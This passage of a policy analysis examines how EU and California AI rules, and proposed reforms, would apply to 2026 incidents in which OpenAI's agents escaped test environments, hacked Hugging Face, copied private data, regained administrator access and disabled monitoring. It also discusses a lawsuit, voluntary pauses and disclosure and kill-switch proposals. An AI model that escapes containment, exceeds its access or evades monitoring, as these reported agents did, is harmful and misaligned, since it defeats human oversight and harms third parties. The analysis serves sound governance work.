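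The July attack does not clearly fit any of these results. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is unlikely to be critical infrastructure, and it contained the attack. The agents copied private data, which could have breached data protection law if the data identified people in the EU, but OpenAI's account does not make clear whether it did. Compromised servers and stolen code might count as serious harm to property, although the Act does not specify whether this covers digital losses. Unlike SB 53, the Act requires neither injury nor a billion-dollar loss.

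The Code is much closer to the facts. Measure 9.3 sets a deadline for the first report according to the type of incident:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline after the signatory learns of the involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
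| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The five-day category matches what happened at Hugging Face almost exactly. The five days start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, or that it was reasonably likely to have been. OpenAI reached that point on 20 July, so a first report was due by 25 July. OpenAI would then have had to update the report at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The first update would have been due by 22 August, four days before OpenAI published its technical report.

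The Code's drafters evidently regarded a serious cybersecurity breach as reportable in itself. One could object that such breaches are missing from the Act's definition and that Measure 9.3 only sets deadlines for incidents that already meet it, so OpenAI had to report the attack only if it also caused, for example, serious harm to property. But the Code already has separate deadlines for each result in the definition, so a deadline for cybersecurity breaches would add very little on that reading. The Code does not define "serious", but OpenAI would have trouble denying that the attack was serious, having called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" in its first disclosure. The AI Office would have to treat reporting such a breach as a commitment under the Code, because the Code cannot enlarge the duty in Article 55.

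Even if the attack was not a serious incident, it was a near miss, as were the agents' escapes in May and June. Under the Code, signatories should use near misses when they identify risks and decide whether to update their Frameworks and Model Reports. They should also mention related near misses when they report a serious incident. But the Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss on its own, so the AI Office could learn about the May escapes months later, in a document about something else.

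#### The unreleased model and GPT-5.6 Sol

All of this assumes that the Act covers the models involved. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it added that the second model was an internal research prototype, never intended for public release. The correction matters legally because a pre-release model is like Model A, which the Commission regards as covered throughout its lifecycle, while an internal prototype is like Model B, whose coverage is unsettled.

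OpenAI also has a stronger case for excluding the prototype than for excluding Model B. Article 2(8) excludes testing of a model before it goes on the market or into service, and the prototype was being tested when it attacked Hugging Face. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to trials a company deliberately conducts outside a laboratory. OpenAI had set up a simulated environment, and the agents left it. The Office could reply that OpenAI had already put the prototype into service because staff had used it for research, but it would then have to show that a company's own use counts as putting a model into service.

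The AI Office has an easier case with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI describes the model as commercially available, having released a preview in June and the full version in July. If OpenAI sold it in the EU, as it does its other models, it had to meet the duties in Article 55 for the model by the time it discovered the attack or very soon afterwards. The agents in the test ran on a version with fewer safeguards, but the Commission treats such versions as part of the same model's lifecycle. The exclusion for testing before release would not help OpenAI once the model was on the market.

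GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part in the attack. One of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and others copied small amounts of private data. OpenAI could argue that this was not serious on its own. But the Code's test is whether a model's involvement directly or indirectly led to the breach, and GPT-5.6 agents also took part in the message board through which the attack grew. A truthful report on GPT-5.6 Sol would have had to explain the rest of the attack, including the prototype's role. If only the prototype had attacked Hugging Face, the Office could not have learned of it this way. This fits Herbosch's view that similar incidents may fall outside the duty to report.

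On 19 July, agents running on a third model regained administrator access to OpenAI's internal software service. OpenAI says that this model was not intended for release, and that it belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra but had different later training. Astra went on sale in September. If the two share a pre-training run, they would count as one model under the Commission's broad view of the model lifecycle, and OpenAI would have duties for both.

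#### What the AI Office learned

OpenAI's posts of 21 July and 26 August describe notices to Hugging Face, the owners of other affected accounts and the developer of the software service. Neither post mentions a report to the AI Office, though the Office could read the 21 July announcement. OpenAI had voluntarily disclosed the documents that the Office later found insufficient, which suggests that the company did not regard them as a legally required report. The Office therefore had to ask for information that a report under the Code should have included.

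In August 2025, when SB 53 was still a bill, OpenAI (2025) urged California to treat companies that signed the EU Code as compliant with the state's rules. If California had agreed, the Code's five-day deadline would have been the most relevant rule for this incident in both California and the EU, and OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that it had nothing to report.

### California's lawsuit

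California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the Hugging Face attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). His office subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). On 16 November, he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

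California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws on its first page, but not SB 53. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code allows public authorities to act against a public nuisance, which is roughly something that endangers or interferes with the community as a whole. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

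Some of these allegations resemble violations of SB 53's rules on misleading statements and published frameworks. Section 17200 also lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case. But the older laws suit Bonta better, because the state had already said that the attack was below SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 also provides only for penalties, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A nuisance claim also does not depend on whether a test counts as internal use or whether the model was for sale.

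The state's position is consistent because SB 53 mostly concerns how much harm a model has done, while a nuisance case can also concern the danger to the public from what a company is still doing. But Bonta has to show such a danger, and the known victims of the July attack were a few technology companies and their users. The complaint therefore cites similar attacks by OpenAI's agents that came to light after July, including one on foreign government databases holding health information. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

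That number matters for SB 53 even if Bonta loses. If nobody was injured and no model deceived OpenAI in the way the statute describes, OpenAI could have lost control 80 times without having to report any of the incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give details of every incident it knew about and answered the subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

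### The September pause

After the July attack, OpenAI paused some aspects of training for two weeks, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

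In early July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, but OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days later. It then tightened its internal rules. In September, it stopped work on its most capable models for eleven days because of limited internet access.

Neither SB 53 nor the Code required either pause, and probably neither would require a report of limited internet access. Without an injury or a disaster, SB 53 would cover the September event only if the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. Under the Code, the event looks like a near miss involving a model that was not on the market. A company that stops early is therefore less likely to have to report anything. That is reasonable for a single event, but regulators also miss the early cases that would show them a pattern, like the one at OpenAI from May to July.

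In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Bonta's complaint as Boone describes it. This could fit SB 53's deception clause better than the July attack does. If it happened during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply, but the state would still have to show that the agents used deception in a way that demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The public would not necessarily know if OpenAI reported it to OES, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests.

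## Proposals to close the gaps, and what developers do voluntarily

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared how the EU rules, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law treat models that only their developer uses. They found three gaps. Some rules leave it unclear whether they cover internal use. Rules that do cover it tend to rely on assessments at fixed points, although an internal model can change every day. And regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal models exist or what those models do. Kwon and Casper trace the gaps to product-safety law, which assumes that a company first develops a product and then sells it, and that the danger starts with the sale.

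The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, has all three gaps. It would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. But it would prohibit only releasing a model without complying, and the department could send requests only to companies it knows about. The company behind Model B could ignore such a law for years unless an employee spoke up.

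Kwon and Casper describe possible remedies and their drawbacks without choosing among them. Since the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and California have made more specific proposals.

### Which models the rules should cover

Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a model does, regardless of what its developer calls the work. A model would be covered if the company relies on its output, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. Model B would be covered on 1 March. Regulators would still need the company to tell them about the access and the safeguards.

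A cap on the total computing a company can use to run a model before the rules apply would be easier to verify and harder to game. It would also limit how much work the model could do before then. But computing is a crude measure of danger, because harmless work can use more of it than dangerous work.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) wrote *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their definition covers any model that does "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the model too. Model A would therefore still be covered after its release on 1 July. The definition leaves out some sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, because it is designed for risks to AI development.

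On 21 August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted in Chen (2026), *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models at an earlier stage, during training and evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents, which it defines as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models cannot get around a company's internal controls.

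The proposal would have covered the July attack's research prototype, which OpenAI was evaluating and never meant to release. SB 53 requires developers to report incidents at any stage, but almost always only after an injury or a disaster. OpenAI's definition requires neither. The proposal would do less in Model B's case. If legislators took the words "training or evaluation" literally, the monitoring duty would end on 1 March, when Model B starts work.

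OpenAI's definition also leaves out harm that stays inside the company. It would not cover an agent that weakens the safety tests for the next model, or agents that switch off their developer's monitoring, as OpenAI's agents did, because neither involves stealing an outsider's secrets. The proposed security rules might cover the disabling of monitoring. The state would learn nothing from monitoring unless the amendment also required companies to report what they find.

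### Models that change between assessments

Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January, then retrains a little every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the model may be much more capable, yet the company may owe no new disclosure if it regards each change as immaterial. If each weekly update made an agent 2% better at a task, and the company ignored changes that small, the agent would be about 67% better after half a year (1.02^26 ≈ 1.67). A company can also turn one assessed model into several versions and develop each separately.

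One remedy would require a company to reassess a model when tests reveal sophisticated deception, when the model starts a listed type of work, or when staff report a pattern of worrying behaviour. Companies could train models to pass the tests, and someone would have to keep the list of work types current. Kwon and Casper also consider continuous oversight, in which companies keep auditable records of every modification and regulators inspect them periodically. This fits internal models better, but it needs inspectors with the expertise to understand the records.

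Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report whenever their internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. Part of this comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, which proposed that companies update a report when something undermines their earlier argument that a model is safe. Developers would file a full report after a large jump in a model's ability, but little more than a confirmation if the model hadn't changed. For Model B, the company would report on 1 March and again by 30 May, 28 August and 26 November. Charnock and colleagues admit that frequent triggers might tempt companies to rush their reports.

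California's recommendations of 18 November go further and would have outsiders do the testing. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Governor Newsom conceded when SB 53 passed that it "does a little, not enough". In September 2026 he issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents that worked together to defeat companies' security measures. The state's Government Operations Agency then wrote the recommendations with advice from four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services (OES).

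The agency proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment", according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Standards for all AI companies could also bind a well-funded laboratory with almost no sales, which SB 53's revenue test exempts from most duties. California has already begun to organise testers through two laws that Newsom signed in September. SB 813 sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors.

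This proposal could do the most of the proposed legal changes for a model that is never released, because SB 53 now requires no outside check of internal models. But if "deployment" keeps its narrow meaning in SB 53, Model B would be tested independently while the company trained it and perhaps not while agents ran on it. Legislators could fix this by adding "use" to the list of stages, a word the Code already includes.

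### What regulators can find out

Kwon and Casper point out that regulators need to know about a model before they can ask about it, yet asking is often how they would find out. New York has solved part of this problem. Its RAISE Act repeats SB 53's rules on internal use almost word for word, but it also requires large developers to register with the Department of Financial Services before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. The register lists companies, not their models, so it could include Model B's developer without revealing that Model B exists.

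Kwon and Casper propose building on California's quarterly summaries. The state could require companies to send OES the underlying evaluation data and methods, set criteria for an adequate assessment, and decide in advance what happens when a company reports a dangerous ability. Charnock and colleagues list what such a report should contain, because neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies this in as much detail. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot easily verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them. Even with access, how much an evaluator could confirm varies by item.

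| Category | What the developer would disclose | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where they are stronger; scores on tests of AI research and coding; share of the company's model-running computing that goes to internal models | Evaluators can rerun the tests if they get the model. The computing share comes from company records |
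| Usage | Types of task; how long agents work without human steering; share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | Logs and review records, if the evaluator chooses the sample. Records cannot prove that the reviewer understood the change |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other safeguards; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment | Testers can attack the safeguards themselves. A model that recognises a misalignment test may behave well for it |
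| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; which behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond | Officials can compare the rules with agents' actual permissions. Only staff can say whether managers follow them |

Attacks on safeguards by outside testers have the best record. Besides METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring, Charnock and colleagues cite government testers in Britain and the United States, who found ways around non-public safety filters that Anthropic and OpenAI had given them. Benchmark scores are easy to compare but are becoming less useful, since the strongest models score near the maximum on some tests.

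Charnock and colleagues would start with four items that take companies little effort to report: the behaviours they watch for and their planned responses, the gap in ability between internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. OES would learn most about Model B from the gap in ability, because nobody outside the company can measure it. The review figure could mislead, since the company in the invented case of the weakened safety tests would truthfully report that experts reviewed 100% of changes. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a later version could also count the defects reviewers find, which would be more informative. A reviewer who approved 200 harmful edits and reported no defects would at least stand out from one who found ten.

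They prefer a separate, regular report to an extra section in the documents that accompany a new product, because those documents would miss work unconnected with a release. The public would get a short version, and OES, the AI Office or a trusted evaluator would get the details. No new law is necessary. A company could send OES such a report on Model B next quarter as its summary under SB 53.

Whether companies would report honestly is disputed. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. But that requires somebody to check the record against the facts, and Kwon and Casper note that regulators have no technical means of doing so. Americans for Responsible Innovation observes that enforcement of SB 53 will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. For Model B, a check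 might happen only after an accident, so the record deters dishonesty less than it would for a product.

The Carnegie report of 10 November, by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, discusses how California should implement its existing law, including which companies it should bind, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. It also concludes that the state will need better evaluators and fuller reports of serious incidents, and will have to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research.

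Detail in frameworks matters most for an unreleased model, because a framework is the only public document that SB 53 requires to address internal use. If the state persuaded companies to name the event that triggers a review before extensive internal use, Model B would get a real checkpoint without an amendment. But the report is advice, and SB 53 gives OES no power to make companies follow it. The report may still have some influence inside the state government, because one of its writers, Michael Chen, now works at OES. Another writer now works at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI.

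### Penalties and emergency powers

Better information is of limited use if a company faces no penalty for ignoring it. Kwon and Casper list fines that grow with revenue, personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal models, and a ban on releasing products until the company shows that its internal use complies. The ban would give regulators leverage over Model B. They cannot recall it, because it was never on the market, but they could block the company's next product.

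California's agency proposed a more direct power that would let the state order a company to shut down a model immediately in an emergency. Companies would have to develop verified ways of doing this. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Such an order could stop Model B because it would apply to running models, whether or not they are on sale.

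However, officials would have to know that Model B was out of control, and the company itself might not know, as OpenAI did not during the July attack. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* adds that nobody has settled which evidence would justify an order, or whether the shutdown procedures work. A company could help answer the second question by stopping its own internal agents in a drill, and the state could ask for the results.

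The agency also wants power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor's office describes as a model designing its successor without human input. Read strictly, this definition would make the cap irrelevant to current work, because people still supervise even the research that Claude leads at Anthropic. Model B could write nearly all the code for the next model without triggering the cap, as long as a person approved the plan. A useful cap would have to apply earlier, for example when models do a given share of research tasks or speed up research by a given amount, and someone would have to measure this independently.

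None of these recommendations is law. Newsom, who leaves office in January, presents them as a blueprint for legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Pressure for federal action is also growing, partly from the companies' own staff. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes 23 recommendations and cites a July call from more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research.

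### What developers do without a legal duty

OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. It has also introduced safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough for its next step. The first review comes at the point that SB 53 and the Code leave vague, and Model B would have to pass it on 1 March. That review would have helped less in July, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being evaluated. For that earlier stage, OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access.

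Only OpenAI enforces the review. If the company added the review to the framework it published under SB 53, skipping it would break state law. The Midas Project's complaint shows that a promise's legal force can depend on which document contains it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, meaning work that makes models more powerful. That is longer than the 24 hours Anthropic set aside to test Claude Mythos Preview before wide internal use, which Charnock and colleagues cite as good practice. It is half the 20 business days that the Code suggests for most full evaluations.

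The wait gives staff time to find a model's faults before the model can pass them on to its successor. It covers one kind of work, so it would not by itself keep a new model from other jobs with access to the company's systems. The burden is modest because researchers can keep using the previous model. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and can end it at any time. As with OpenAI's review, the promise would bind Anthropic under SB 53 only if the company added it to its compliance framework.

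The federal effort is also voluntary. On 3 December, the White House said that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for all AI. The companies signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September.

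The auditors will therefore start a month before they have standards to audit against. An audit of a company's controls could cover Model B more easily than an audit of its products, depending on whether the January standards mention internal use. No law penalises a company for missing a deadline under the accord, but a company that misdescribes what it has done could face legal action. SB 53 prohibits misleading statements about how companies manage catastrophic risk, and California's suit against OpenAI rests partly on what it told the public about its testing.

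### The case against tighter rules

Critics of stricter rules worry mainly about research, and Kwon and Casper accept that badly drawn rules could burden legitimate experiments. Charnock and colleagues have not calculated what the reports they propose would cost, but they expect most of the expense to come at the start, when a company inventories its internal models. Large developers already write much of the material for other purposes, so reporting alone should be affordable.

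Mandatory testing before internal use would be far more burdensome. If a company gave staff a new snapshot every week and each needed 20 business days of evaluation first, staff would always work with a model at least four weeks old. That is about half of the two-month lead that METR estimated for internal models over public ones. The delay would also hold up safety researchers, who need the newest model to find its faults. Kwon and Casper reply that companies should meet the requirements they already meet for products, but that would defeat the purpose of helpful-only versions. It would be better to match the tests to the access. Researchers could study a new snapshot in isolation from the first day, and its agents would get access to the training cluster only after a fuller evaluation.

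Reporting also creates sensitive information that could leak. A detailed account of a company's monitoring would help a thief, a rival or, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a misaligned model trying to evade it. Publishing how much computing power goes to internal models could also push competitors to speed up. These are good reasons not to publish such details, but weaker reasons to withhold them from regulators. American nuclear regulators have on-site inspectors with access to live monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial protocols before testing begins. Kwon and Casper add that competition already discourages companies from isolating their development systems properly, so an internal model may be less secure at its developer than a report about it would be at OES. Still, an office holding full evaluation data from every leading developer would be an attractive target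 and would need correspondingly strong security.

A subtler objection is that companies may look less hard for problems if they have to report what they find. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk for public disclosures. It remains under SB 53 even though the summaries are confidential, because a company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. Confidentiality reduces the incentive to avoid looking for problems, and requiring assessments would reduce it further.

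Opponents can fairly say that nobody has defined internal use well, since training, testing and use overlap. But legislators can avoid much of the difficulty by covering development and use together, as the Code does in most places. Companies would then gain nothing by relabelling one as the other. Where a rule must apply only to risky work, the list of privileged tasks is more precise than the word "extensively" in SB 53, which companies already have to interpret for themselves.

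Thresholds are harder to defend. Developers can already use distillation to stay below 10^26 operations, and a threshold that separates dangerous models from safe ones this year may not do so next year. Ziosi and her co-authors worry about locking in bad rules, but they also warn that waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed. Revision is slow in California because only the Legislature can change the definitions. Earlier drafts of SB 53 let the Attorney General update them by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and restoring that power would help keep the numbers current. Rules based on tasks would need less updating, because whether a model can change the code that trains its successor will still matter when 10^26 operations is an ordinary training run.
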